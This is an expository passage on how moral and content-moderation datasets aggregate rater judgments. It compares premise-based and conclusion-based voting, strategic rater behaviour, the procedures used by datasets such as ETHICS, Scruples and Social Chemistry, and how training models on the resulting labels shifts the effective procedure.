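Raters can also answer a factual question differently if they know that a rule depends on it, as Balagopalan and colleagues found when they studied codes for clothing, meals, pets and comments. The clothing code banned high skin exposure, text or images, and short shorts or skirts. The meal code banned meals with high sugar content, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. A dog was unsuitable for the apartment building if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive. The comment code banned negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language.

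Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person could work under only one condition per code. Raters in the descriptive condition answered only the feature questions, while those in the normative condition also read the code and gave a verdict.

The share of raters whose answers implied a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. The average share was higher in the descriptive condition, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets.

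On 11 of the 12 features, raters in the normative condition were less likely to say that the feature was present, so they were not just applying the rule more loosely. For example, raters who knew that a large dog would lose its place in the building were less likely to call a dog large.

The gap was generally wider for disputed items, meaning those where at least 20 percent of raters in the descriptive condition disagreed with the rest. For meals, 63 percent of disputed items received significantly different judgments in the two conditions.

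The researchers tested several explanations. One was that the normative condition gave people more context, since a skirt that looks ordinary at a party may look short in an office. So they asked another group about the features after mentioning the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes. The answers still differed significantly from the normative ones. For comments, the added context increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4 to 10 percent. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference in a smaller sample, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the features.

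The order result is reassuring about the risk that raters fit their feature answers to a verdict they have just given. It does not rule out the problem, because raters in the normative condition had read the code whichever question came first. Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that their effect is the one Holyoak found, since their raters dealt with a simple rule on a single screen and did not have to weigh evidence over a trial.

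Their preferred explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could count against someone. Calling a dog large is at worst inaccurate, but finding a violation could harm the dog's owner. If that is right, the effect should be at least as strong for moral verdicts, where a "yes" amounts to an accusation. The study did not test this, and features such as harm and consent are harder to judge than a dog's size.

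The researchers applied the code to each rater's answers before averaging, so their method resembles a conclusion-based procedure. A separate vote on each feature could have given very different results. Suppose 40 percent of raters see each of the three banned features, and their judgments of the three are independent. Then 78 percent of raters (1 − 0.6³) see at least one, and the item counts as a violation. If raters voted on each feature separately, none would get a majority, so the item would pass.

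The researchers also trained models on the two sets of judgments and tested how well each model predicted new judgments from the normative condition. The models trained on descriptive answers were less accurate and predicted too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20 to 40 percent of the labels were corrupted or 50 to 95 percent of the data was discarded.

This counts as a loss because the researchers wanted to reproduce the judgments people would make about violations, so they took the direct judgments as their target. They leave open whether it is better to establish the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it, and they point out that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons. A team that regards the benefit of the doubt as a distortion could prefer the feature answers. The sizes of the gaps also depend on the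 items, which the researchers picked because at least one banned feature was arguably present. A random sample would probably contain more clear cases and show smaller gaps.

### Raters who want a particular label

So far the raters have been mistaken or inconsistent, but honest. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List ask when someone could gain by giving an answer they don't believe. In the poems case, honest answers lead to the premise-based label "wrong", although raters 2 and 3 both think the reading was not wrong. Rater 3, who saw no harm but thought consent was missing, can change the label by pretending to think the flatmate had consented, because missing consent then has only one vote. Rater 2 can do the same by denying the harm.

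Neither of them would have a reason to lie under the conclusion-based procedure, because they want the label "not wrong" and the best way to get it is to vote for it. Rater 1, who wants "wrong", has no reason to lie under either procedure.

Whether people use such opportunities depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List call people outcome-oriented if they care only about the group's conclusion, and reason-oriented if they care only about its answers on the premises. A reason-oriented rater who thinks consent was missing wants the dataset to record that, and voting the other way can only make this less likely. Premise-based voting is therefore safe from manipulation if all raters are reason-oriented, but not if they are outcome-oriented.

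Under an "all required" rule, an outcome-oriented rater who wants "not wrong" can never do better than to deny every feature, and one who wants "wrong" can never do better than to accept every feature, however the others vote. If everyone does this with the poems, rater 1 accepts both features and the other two deny both. Both features fail, and the label is "not wrong", as in the conclusion-based procedure. Dietrich and List prove that when outcome-oriented voters follow these strategies, the two procedures reach the same conclusion for any set of opinions.

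The labels would then be the same, but the published features would mislead readers. They would list the reading as harmless and the flatmate as having consented, when a majority of the raters privately believe the opposite of each. This kind of voting does the most harm to a team that uses the premise-based procedure in order to publish reasons.

A better voting method can't solve the problem completely. Dietrich and List consider questions linked by an "all required" or "any one suffices" rule. They show that if a method must accept every consistent set of opinions, always give complete and consistent answers, and fix no answer in advance, only a dictatorship rules out every opportunity to manipulate. This result doesn't apply to the conclusion-based procedure because it gives no answers about the features.

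Their later work extends the problem to numerical ratings. Suppose three raters score the harm in a case at 30, 40 and 80 out of 100. The average is 50. The third rater, who thinks that is too low, can raise it to about 57 by reporting 100, but the median stays at 40. Dietrich and List prove that raters cannot manipulate the median in this way on any single question, though medians can be inconsistent across connected questions, as with the estimates of a country's output. Taking medians for the features and calculating the verdict from them restores consistency. It also prevents raters from manipulating the features, but they can still manipulate the verdict.

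### Raters who all want the correct label

Raters may have no preference for either label and disagree only because they noticed different things. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) analyzes this situation. In its model, everyone accepts the same connection rule and wants the label that fits the facts, but each person has an unreliable impression of each feature.

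Such people may still have a reason to vote against their own impression. Bozbay (2015) explains in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues* that a vote changes the result only when the other votes are balanced, and that this balance is evidence about the correct verdict. For example, if three raters with a competence of 0.6 on each feature vote on the verdict, the third rater's vote matters only when the first two disagree. If those two vote honestly, they disagree in 46 percent of cases where the act is wrong, 36 percent where it has one feature, and 27 percent where it has neither. Their disagreement therefore makes "wrong" more likely. If wrong acts are common enough, this evidence can outweigh the third rater's own impression.

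De Clippel and Eliaz compare the equilibria of the two procedures. An equilibrium is a way of voting in which nobody can improve the group's expected result by changing only their own strategy. They prove that a group can achieve by voting on the features whatever it can achieve in an equilibrium by voting on the verdict. This is possible because, under an "all required" rule, raters can accept every feature whenever they would have voted "wrong" and deny every feature whenever they would have voted "not wrong", so the vote on the features exactly reproduces the vote on the verdict.

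Outcome-oriented raters use the same two extreme answers to get their way, but raters here can also give other answers. The premise-based procedure therefore lets them report more of what they know, which in some cases makes it strictly better. De Clippel and Eliaz give an example with three people and three premises, in which the correct decision depends on whether two of the premises hold. Honest voting on the premises leads to a mistake in 12.5 percent of cases, compared with 17.2 percent for the best possible way of voting on the outcome. Voting on the outcome this well also requires people who have seen only one of the two relevant premises to vote against their own impression one time in five.

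This conflicts with the finding that three weak but honest raters do slightly better by voting on verdicts. The results differ because de Clippel and Eliaz let people choose the best way to vote under each procedure. They prove that a good way to use the premise-based procedure exists, but not that it is honest voting.

The advantage generally disappears in large groups, because voting on the outcome also becomes almost perfectly accurate. That result, too, depends on raters voting strategically. With a competence of 0.6, only 36 percent of honest raters recognize a wrong act, so a large panel misses it. If raters who see both features always vote "wrong", and the rest do so 30 percent of the time, the share of "wrong" votes is about 55 percent for acts that are wrong, 47 percent for acts with one feature, and 41 percent for acts with neither. A large enough panel will then label all three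 kinds of act correctly.

A labeling team shouldn't ask its raters to vote at random against their own judgment. It can get the same benefit by collecting honest verdicts and lowering the threshold. "Wrong" verdicts make up 36 percent of honest verdicts on wrong acts and at most 24 percent on innocent ones, so the team could label an act "wrong" whenever more than 30 percent of raters say so. With 101 raters, this recognizes about 89 percent of wrong acts, compared with 0.2 percent under a simple majority, and mislabels between 7 and 8 percent of acts with one feature. The premise-based procedure still does better, recognizing about 96 percent of wrong acts and mislabeling about 2 percent of acts with one feature. If the raters are weaker than the team thinks, with a competence below about 0.55, fewer than 30 percent of them recognize a wrong act, so a large panel using the lower threshold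 will usually miss it.

The result for large groups has exceptions. De Clippel and Eliaz construct one in which the mixture of impressions people get from one kind of innocent act lies between the mixtures they get from two kinds of wrong act. Any way of voting on the outcome that catches both kinds of wrong act must then also condemn the innocent one, but voting on the premises can still distinguish the innocent act from the wrong ones. Such exceptions are rare in the model, and almost any small change to the probabilities removes them.

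Another response is to design the vote so that voters do best by reporting their honest judgments. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, look for voting rules that make full use of what everyone knows when all voters want the truth. They find that in some cases the right choice is a quota rule, which accepts each feature if its share of "yes" votes exceeds a set level. The level can differ between features, so a team might require two-thirds of the vote for missing consent and a bare majority for harm.

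Bozbay's later paper shows how much this depends on the features being logically independent. Suppose raters answer both "Did he do it on purpose?" and "Was it an accident?", where the answers can't both be yes. If the raters want the group to get both answers right, no voting rule makes honest answers an efficient use of their information. If they care only about a conclusion drawn from the answers, such a rule exists only in rare cases, and it is never a quota rule. This gives teams another reason to avoid overlapping features. De Clippel and Eliaz add the practical objection that tailored quotas require the designer to know the probabilities precisely and change the quotas whenever the probabilities change.

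### What paid raters want

In both groups of models, people care about the final label, either because they favor one or because they want the correct one. A person who labels several hundred cases for an hourly wage may not care about the label and is more likely to want to finish quickly and get paid. Balagopalan and colleagues aimed to pay at least 12 dollars an hour, accepted only people whose past work had an approval rating above 98 percent, and rejected jobs that failed attention checks. These measures discourage careless answers, but they don't give raters a reason to care whether a dog counts as large.

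To manipulate a premise-based label, a rater also has to know or guess the connection rule and realize that the team will ignore any direct verdict. Raters in the descriptive condition of that study could not have manipulated the result deliberately, because they never saw the code. Hiding the rule protects against strategic answers, but it also removes the benefit of the doubt that people give when they know what their answers will be used for.

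The risk is greater with raters who have a stake in the subject. Volunteers who moderate their own forum may want a certain user's posts to count as abuse, and campaigners may want certain acts to count as wrong. Dietrich and List distinguish believing something from wanting the group to accept it. Their example is an oil company owner who believes that emissions warm the planet but would rather the committee didn't say so, because that would lead to higher taxes. Some paid raters may have similar motives on politically contested cases.

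Payment can create other strategic motives that none of these models include. If a team rewards raters for agreeing with the majority, or drops those who often disagree, the safest answer is the one a rater expects others to give. Raters will then tend to repeat the conventional view of a case, and their mistakes will be linked even though they never communicate. A questionnaire's layout can also encourage strategic answers. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, only raters who called an action wrong had to tick principles as well. Nothing suggests that those raters avoided "wrong" verdicts to skip this step, but hurried workers might. Asking everyone the same questions, as Balagopalan and colleagues did within each condition, removes that incentive.

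## Which procedure existing moral datasets use

People who build moral datasets rarely call their method premise-based or conclusion-based, but their papers usually give enough detail to classify it. Four questions settle most cases:

1. What did each rater answer: questions about features, a question about the verdict, or both?
2. Who applied the connection rule: each rater, the team, or nobody?
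3. Did the team merge the raters' answers before or after someone applied the rule?
4. What did the team release: every rater's answers, vote counts, or only the final labels?

The answers to the first three identify the procedure.

| Raters answer | Who applies the rule | The vote is on | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdict | each rater, privately | verdicts | conclusion-based |
| features | the team, to each rater's answers | derived verdicts | conclusion-based |
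| features | the team, to the majority answers | features | premise-based |
| features | nobody | features | open until a user adds a rule |
| both | each rater, for their own verdict | every question separately | open, and the record may contradict itself |

A dataset can therefore be conclusion-based even if no rater ever gave a verdict, as with one of Balagopalan and colleagues' groups.

The fourth question has no effect on the labels, but it determines whether other people can compute both labels and count the split cases.

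### Verdicts that raters reach on their own

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. For its short commonsense cases, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote pairs of first-person scenarios, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong. Five other workers labeled each scenario, and the team kept it only if at least four of them agreed. Workers weighed considerations such as harm and consent privately, and the team counted only their verdicts, so the procedure is conclusion-based. The label "not wrong" also covers doubtful acts, because the question is whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way.

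The team used the same threshold of four out of five for justice and duty, where workers judged whether a claim or an excuse was reasonable. For the virtue category, all three workers had to agree on whether a character showed a trait such as honesty. Those answers resemble features, but ETHICS has no rule for turning them into a judgment of the act.

In the utilitarian category, the rule for keeping a ranking could describe either procedure. Workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be, and seven other workers checked each neighboring pair. The team kept a set of scenarios if "a majority agreed with all adjacent comparisons". This could mean that each comparison won its own majority, or that most workers accepted every comparison. Suppose the same seven workers check a set with two comparisons. Three accept both, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. Each comparison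 passes by five votes to two, but only three workers accept the whole ranking. The team would keep this set if it counted votes on each comparison, but drop it if it counted votes on the whole ranking.

Hendrycks and colleagues checked the commonsense labels across cultures by having ten English-speaking workers from India judge each short test case. The workers' majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9 percent of the time, and the team suspected that idioms and misunderstandings explained many of the mismatches. The figure compares one group's majority with another's, so we can infer little from it about how often individual raters disagreed.

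Several datasets take their verdicts from the Reddit forum that Munir and colleagues studied, but they count the votes differently. For its longer cases, *ETHICS* added up the upvotes on all comments that gave the same verdict, and kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) counted each direct reply to the post as one vote. The forum's own verdict follows the highest-scoring comment.

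Suppose ten comments with five upvotes each blame the poster, and one comment with 80 upvotes clears him. If every comment counts equally, he is in the wrong by ten votes to one. If the top comment decides, he is in the right. If upvotes are counted, 62 percent clear him, which is too little agreement for ETHICS to include the post. All three methods aggregate verdicts, so knowing that a dataset is conclusion-based is not enough to predict its labels.

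### Two questions inside one verdict

Scruples contains 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 votes from November 2018 to April 2019, with a median of eight votes per anecdote. Voters judged that the anecdote's author, the other person, everybody or nobody was in the wrong, or asked for more information. The label is the answer with the most votes, and the dataset includes the count for each answer.

Each verdict in this dataset combines the answers to two questions, whether the author was wrong and whether the other person was. A vote for "author" means yes to the first and no to the second, and a vote for "everybody" means yes to both.

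| Vote | Number of votes | Was the author wrong? | Was the other person wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 3 | no | yes |
| Author | 2 | yes | no |
| Everybody | 2 | yes | yes |
| Majority | | yes, 4 to 3 | yes, 5 to 2 |

The most common vote is "other", so Scruples would choose that label and clear the man, although four of the seven people blame him. Voting separately on the two questions would give "everybody". Scruples therefore uses the plurality vote on whole sets of answers, which Hartmann and Sprenger proposed as an alternative to the premise-based procedure.

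Because each vote answers both questions, a user can find all the cases of this kind from the published counts, without knowing who cast which vote. The user only has to decide how to treat requests for more information, which answer neither question. Counting these cases would provide a measurement that moral annotation still lacks. It would not show disagreement over harm, promises or consent, because nobody asked the commenters about those.

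### Features with no rule attached

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains features but no verdicts. It draws on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) describes how trained raters labeled 35,000 tweets. Several raters read each tweet and ticked whichever of the ten labels they found relevant, or "non-moral" if none applied.

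Annotators were not asked whether anyone had acted wrongly, and there is no rule for deriving a verdict from their labels. A later user has to supply one. By applying it before or after the vote, that user also chooses between conclusion-based and premise-based aggregation, perhaps without noticing.

The corpus even leaves open how to merge the raters' labels. One tweet described how the police had beaten Freddie Gray, an unarmed man who died after spinal surgery. Harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral" each received two raters' votes, and authority and subversion received one each. To train their classifier, Mokhberian and colleagues kept only the most common label for each tweet and broke ties at random, so this tweet could be labeled "harm" or "non-moral". Because each tweet keeps only one label, no tweet could satisfy a user's rule that requires both harm and betrayal.

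Taking a separate majority vote on each label avoids that problem but can produce a contradiction. If one of three raters ticks only harm, another only cheating and the third only "non-moral", no label gets a majority. The merged record then has no moral concern marked, but "non-moral" isn't marked either, although a tweet with no moral concern is non-moral by definition. This happens because two of the raters found a moral concern, but not the same one. So a dataset without verdicts can still have inconsistent records if one of its labels depends logically on the others.

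The conclusion-based procedure can't be used on a related corpus of news articles, even with every rater's answers, because no rater answered all the feature questions about the same article. Raters highlighted passages that reflected a moral foundation, but the researchers randomly assigned each rater only one foundation per article. A rater who looked for harm in an article, for example, did not also look for betrayal in it.

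### Features and judgments in one record

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang et al., 2020) collected both kinds of answer. Workers read one-line descriptions of 104,000 situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". In a separate step, a worker broke each rule down into attributes by choosing the moral foundations that fit it and answering how legal the action was where they lived and how much cultural pressure they felt about it. The worker also rated the action on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good".

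The instructions for that rating told workers to transcribe the judgment already in the rule, so it doesn't record their own. A worker who sees nothing wrong with running a blender early in the morning should still enter "bad", and can object only through a separate question about what portion of people would probably agree. A majority vote on the ratings would therefore show how workers understood the rule, not what they thought of the action. The question about agreement doesn't measure their own views either, since it asks them to predict other people's opinions.

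Merging the columns separately can also mix up their meanings, because the agreement question refers to the rating that the worker has just entered. If one worker enters "bad" and another "very bad", they then estimate support for two different claims. A user who takes the most common rating and the average agreement will partly be averaging answers about claims that are no longer in the record. No rule links legality or cultural pressure to the rating, so the merged columns can't logically contradict each other unless a user adds such a rule.

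For most rules there was no vote. The team collected 365,000 breakdowns, so if every rule has at least one, about three quarters or more have exactly one. The exception is a set of 400 rules, 100 from each of four sources, that 50 workers each broke down. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) reuses this set. Its researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the raters' gender, age and income, because the public release leaves these out.

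Social Chemistry also has no overall verdict on a situation. For punching a friend who stole from you, Forbes and colleagues list the rules that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal, that betraying a friend is bad, and that wanting revenge is OK. Like Ross's prima facie duties, each rule bears on the case, and the dataset doesn't rank them. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations have only a few rules, most of them on one side of the question. Its researchers added more by replacing judgment words with their opposites, until every situation had five. A verdict tallied from the original rules would mostly reflect which considerations occurred to the workers.

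The Measuring Hate Speech data from Berkeley come closer to having features and a verdict from the same person. Kennedy and colleagues (2020) had about 11,000 workers label some 50,000 social media comments. Each worker answered ten questions about a comment, including whether it insulted, humiliated or dehumanized a group, and whether it was hate speech. The team then fitted a Rasch model, a statistical model that treats all ten answers as evidence about one underlying scale and corrects for workers who are harsher than others. They did not take a majority vote on any of the questions.

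In that model, the direct verdict is one more piece of evidence alongside the features, much as in the methods that Hartmann and colleagues placed between the two procedures. A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another, so the score can't represent a rule that requires every feature. But the release keeps each worker's answers, so a user can write a rule that derives a premise-based label from the other nine questions and compare it with a vote on the direct verdict.

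Such a comparison is impossible with the ETHICS items that Machidon and colleagues relabeled, because raters who answered "not wrong" ticked no principles. The data therefore don't show whether those raters saw no harm or saw harm and thought it justified.

### The data behind Delphi

The Commonsense Norm Bank holds 1.7 million moral judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) compiled it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* to train Delphi, a language model that predicts people's judgments of everyday situations. According to the later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), about 1.5 million of the items come from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from the Moral Stories collection, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames and 21,000 from ETHICS. Templates turned all the items into questions and answers.

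The Norm Bank therefore has no procedure of its own. An item from the short ETHICS cases has a verdict that at least four of five raters supported. An item from Social Chemistry usually has the judgment of the one person who wrote the rule. The 1.5 million items come from 292,000 rules, or roughly five items per rule, so people made far fewer separate judgments than the dataset's size suggests. The Norm Bank is conclusion-based in the sense that each person weighed the features privately, but most of its verdicts did not come from a majority.

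Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for choosing verdicts over principles. They point out that when someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings, the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people, and there is no conclusive way to decide between them. They also argue that starting from many people's judgments of cases leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing general principles would. The result still reflects the values of the people who made the judgments, who were mainly educated, white Americans. The journal version recommends adding some top-down principles to correct shared prejudices.

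The paper reports that Delphi matched 92.8 percent of held-out judgments. That figure measures how well a model predicts the stored verdicts, and a verdict that only its writer accepts counts as much as one that everybody accepts. In *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, May, Flek and Welch (2024) showed 898 Norm Bank statements containing numbers to three to six raters each, and raters disagreed with the stored verdict in 16 percent of responses. The estimate is rough because raters used the same code for disagreeing with the verdict and for thinking that changing the number made no sense.

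The raters' main task in that study was to replace the number with a range for which the verdict would still hold. For the verdict that you shouldn't spend a certain sum on jewelry, one rater's range covered any amount, and another's covered only 5,000 dollars or more. Each range is in effect a small connection rule with the rater's own threshold. May and colleagues released all the individual ranges, so users can see how raters disagree about the rule itself. The average overlap between two raters' ranges was 0.39 out of 1.

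### Cases that disagreement removes

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, so they discarded scenarios on which raters disagreed. This is reasonable for a test of basic moral knowledge, but it is more likely to remove split cases than others.

Suppose an act is wrong only if two features are present, and five raters judge each case. Each rater is equally likely to accept both features, only the first, only the second, or neither. Before any filtering, the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures give different results in 14.6 percent of cases. If a team keeps only cases where at least four of the five verdicts agree, these splits fall to 4.5 percent of the cases kept and make up a third of those discarded. In every split that remains, one rater accepts both features, two accept only the first, and two accept only the second. The raters therefore vote four to one for "not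 wrong", although each feature has a three-to-two majority.

A stricter agreement filter removes more of the cases where the two procedures give different verdicts. With three raters and two required features, requiring a unanimous verdict removes all of them. With three required features it doesn't, because each rater can reject a different feature, so all three reject the verdict even though a majority accepts each feature. Even the 95 percent threshold for Reddit posts would keep a case where four of 100 voters accept both features, 48 accept only the first and 48 accept only the second, though such a pattern is hard to imagine in practice.

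Nobody can tell how many split cases ETHICS lost, because the raters never answered questions about features. The kept labels depend less on the choice of procedure than unfiltered labels would, so a team can't use them to argue that the procedure hardly matters for ordinary moral cases. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 long Reddit cases with 40 to 60 percent agreement and released them without labels. These cases would be a good place to look for splits if someone collected feature answers for them.

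Filters on features can have a similar effect. Mokhberian and colleagues removed tweets whose labels had high entropy, a measure of how widely the ticks are spread across labels. This improved their classifier on the Twitter corpus, but filtering helped only a little on a corpus of Reddit comments and didn't help on the news corpus. Entropy doesn't distinguish disagreement between raters from agreement that a tweet has several features. If every rater ticks both harm and betrayal, the entropy is the same as if half tick only harm and the other half only betrayal. The filter can therefore discard tweets that raters unanimously consider to have both features, which a rule requiring both would select.

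### Applying a written policy before or after the vote

Content moderators often work from a written policy, but whether this makes their labels premise-based depends on who applies the policy. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate social media comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness. Half saw a definition of the top of the scale that mentioned profane or very rude language, hurtful words, and the aim of insulting a person or group. The other half used their own idea of what is offensive.

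Participants in both halves of the study gave verdicts. The definition encouraged people to use the same rule, but each person still applied it privately, so a majority vote on the ratings would be conclusion-based in either half. A majority vote among Balagopalan and colleagues' raters who read the code for online comments would be conclusion-based for the same reason.

Suppose a moderation team simplifies its policy to "remove a comment if it is vulgar and aimed at someone". Three moderators read a crude joke about cyclists beneath a photo of a man on a bicycle. One thinks it is vulgar and aimed at the man. Another thinks it is vulgar but about cyclists in general, and the third thinks it is aimed at the man but too mild to be vulgar. If each moderator applies the policy, the comment stays up by two votes to one. If the team instead takes a majority vote on each of the two questions and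 applies the same policy to the results, the comment comes down.

D3CODE also contains scores for six moral foundations, which a user could mistake for features of the comments. The scores come from a questionnaire about the raters' own values. They may help explain why a rater found a comment offensive, but they can't be inputs to a connection rule because they don't describe the comment.

Munir and colleagues merged the annotations before applying their rule. GPT-5.1 read each Reddit comment and coded whether harm, intent, empathy and apology were present. A program then merged these codes into one value per feature for the whole post, and the verdict was read from a fixed table. If there was no harm, the post's author is not to blame. If the harm was intentional, the author is the one in the wrong. If it was accidental, nobody is in the wrong when the author showed empathy or apologized,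 and everybody is when the author did neither.

The paper describes the merging step as an optimization problem for a logic solver. Each comment adds a penalty for contradicting its answer on each feature, and the solver finds the answers with the lowest total penalty. Since no constraints link the features, the solver can choose the answer with more weight for each feature separately. The result is a weighted majority vote on each feature followed by a rule, which is the premise-based procedure.

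To weight comments on harm and intent, the model scores each comment from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation and freedom from bias. The program adds the first two scores and multiplies the sum by the third, so weights range from 2 to 50. The paper says that one expert with a weight of 50 would prevail over ten trolls with a weight of 5 each, but the two sides would tie at 50.

A more serious problem is that the model must code every feature as 0 or 1, so a comment that never mentions an apology will probably count as a vote that there was none. If most people in a thread discuss only the harm, the other features could be voted absent because few people mentioned them. Human reviewers accepted 81 percent of the codes they checked, and three reviewers' judgments of 50 posts agreed with the final verdicts 86 percent of the time. Neither check separates the effect of voting on features from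 the effects of the weights and the rule. The team could do that by applying the table to each comment's four codes and then taking the same weighted vote on the resulting verdicts.

### Newer datasets and what users can recompute

Most of the newer work extends the older datasets and keeps their way of producing labels. *EALM* (2023) rewrites ETHICS as questions and answers, with test sets equivalent to the originals, so its labels come from the same votes. *JETHICS* (2025) builds a Japanese dataset with similar categories, including nearly 20,000 items on commonsense morality. The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus extends the earlier corpus's approach from tweets to 16,123 Reddit comments, each labeled by at least three of five trained raters. The 2025 paper on Delphi still uses the 2021 Norm Bank. Munir and colleagues' pipeline, however, changes the procedure by replacing raters with a model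 applied to text that people wrote for another purpose.

The larger change is in what teams release. Mokhberian and colleagues urge dataset builders to publish individual judgments because their method of finding mistakes depends on them. D3CODE and the corpus by May and colleagues were built to preserve disagreement. The table compares what a user can do with each of the main datasets.

| Dataset | What each rater answers | Raters per case | How the team merges answers | Can a user compute both labels? |
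|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, short commonsense cases | was the act clearly wrong? | 5 | keeps cases with 4 in agreement | no |
| Scruples | who was in the wrong? | median of 8 | most common answer | only for blame of the author and of the other person |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | depends on the source | often 1 | depends on the source | no |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | which moral concerns are present? | several | depends on the user | yes, after adding a rule |
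| Social Chemistry 101 | attributes of a written rule | usually 1, but 50 for 400 rules | depends on the user | only for the 400 rules, after adding a connection rule |
| Measuring Hate Speech | nine features and a verdict | varies | one statistical score | yes, after adding a rule |
| D3CODE | how offensive is the comment? | at least 24 | keeps the separate ratings | no, since it has no features |

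D3CODE has the most raters per case of the datasets that use people's own verdicts on every item, but it cannot be used to count disagreements among raters over features.

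## How training a model on the labels can change the procedure

Keeping every rater's answers leaves open how to combine them. If a team trains a model on those answers and takes a single yes or no from it for each case, the team creates merged labels that were not in the dataset. Whether these labels are premise-based or conclusion-based depends on what the model predicts and when the team turns the predictions into a yes or no.

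### A majority vote inside the training

Suppose a model reads a case and outputs a number s between 0 and 1, the probability that a rater will call the act wrong. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the loss. A common loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which charges the model −log of the probability it gave to the rater's actual answer. For separate labels, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, average the loss over all the raters of a case. If k of n raters say "wrong", the average cross-entropy is

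$$L(s)=-\frac{k}{n}\log s-\frac{n-k}{n}\log(1-s)$$

Its slope is

$$L'(s)=-\frac{k}{ns}+\frac{n-k}{n(1-s)}$$

The slope is zero when k(1 − s) = (n − k)s, which gives s = k/n. So the loss is smallest when the model outputs the share of raters who say "wrong". For the poems, that share is one-third. If the team labels an act "wrong" whenever s is above one half, the act gets that label exactly when most raters said "wrong", which is the conclusion-based procedure.

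Squared error also leads the model to predict the share k/n. Absolute error leads it to predict the majority answer, 1 if most raters say "wrong" and 0 if most don't, so no cut-off is needed to get the majority vote.

If the team trains the model on the features instead, the model learns two-thirds for harm and two-thirds for missing consent. Both are above a cut-off of one half, so the rule gives the label "wrong", as in the premise-based procedure.

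A program has to apply the cut-off to each probability before it applies the rule. If it multiplies the two probabilities instead, it gets 4/9 for the poems, and so the label "not wrong". The product equals the share of raters who accept both features only if accepting one is unrelated to accepting the other. Suppose 55 percent of raters accept both features, 5 percent accept only harm, 5 percent accept only missing consent, and 35 percent accept neither. Both procedures label the act "wrong", but multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and so the label "not wrong". A team can avoid this by training the model to predict the share of raters who give each of the four combinations of answers, then computing both labels from those shares.

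### When each case has only a few raters

The derivation assumes that the model can learn a separate share for every case. In practice, a model generalizes, so its output for one case also reflects what raters said about similar cases, and the panel is in effect everyone who judged a case of that kind.

Training a model on the labels can make the two procedures disagree even if they agreed on every story in the data. For example, a dataset might contain 300 nearly identical stories about people who read a flatmate's private writing aloud, with one rater per story. A hundred raters accept both harm and missing consent, a hundred accept only harm, and a hundred accept only missing consent. A lone rater who follows the rule produces the same label under both procedures, so either one gives 100 acts labeled "wrong" and 200 labeled "not wrong". But a model that can't tell the stories apart will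 predict a probability of one-third for "wrong" and two-thirds for each feature. With a cut-off of one half, the verdict model labels all 300 acts "not wrong", while applying the rule to the feature model's predictions labels all 300 "wrong".

A model that generalizes across cases can therefore reproduce the effects of large panels even when each case has few raters. If raters have a competence of 0.6 on each feature, a model that pools labels from many wrong acts learns a probability of "wrong" near 0.36 and labels them all "not wrong", even if each case had one rater.

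Training on majority labels can give a different result from training on individual verdicts, because the model in effect takes a second vote across cases it can't distinguish. Suppose it can't distinguish ten cases, each with three raters. In six cases, two of the three raters say "wrong", and in the other four nobody does. Twelve of the 30 verdicts are "wrong", so a model trained on individual verdicts gives "wrong" a probability of 0.4 and labels the cases "not wrong". Six of the ten majority labels are "wrong", so a model trained on those gives a probability of 0.6 and labels the cases "wrong". An election decided by districts can go against the popular vote in the same way.

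*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on each rater's label with training on the majority label. Training on individual labels can give calibrated predictions, which means that about 60 percent of raters say "wrong" when the model predicts 0.6. Training on majority labels makes the model overconfident, because it learns the probability that a majority says "wrong". If each rater says "wrong" with probability 0.6, that probability is 0.648 with three raters and 0.753 with 11.

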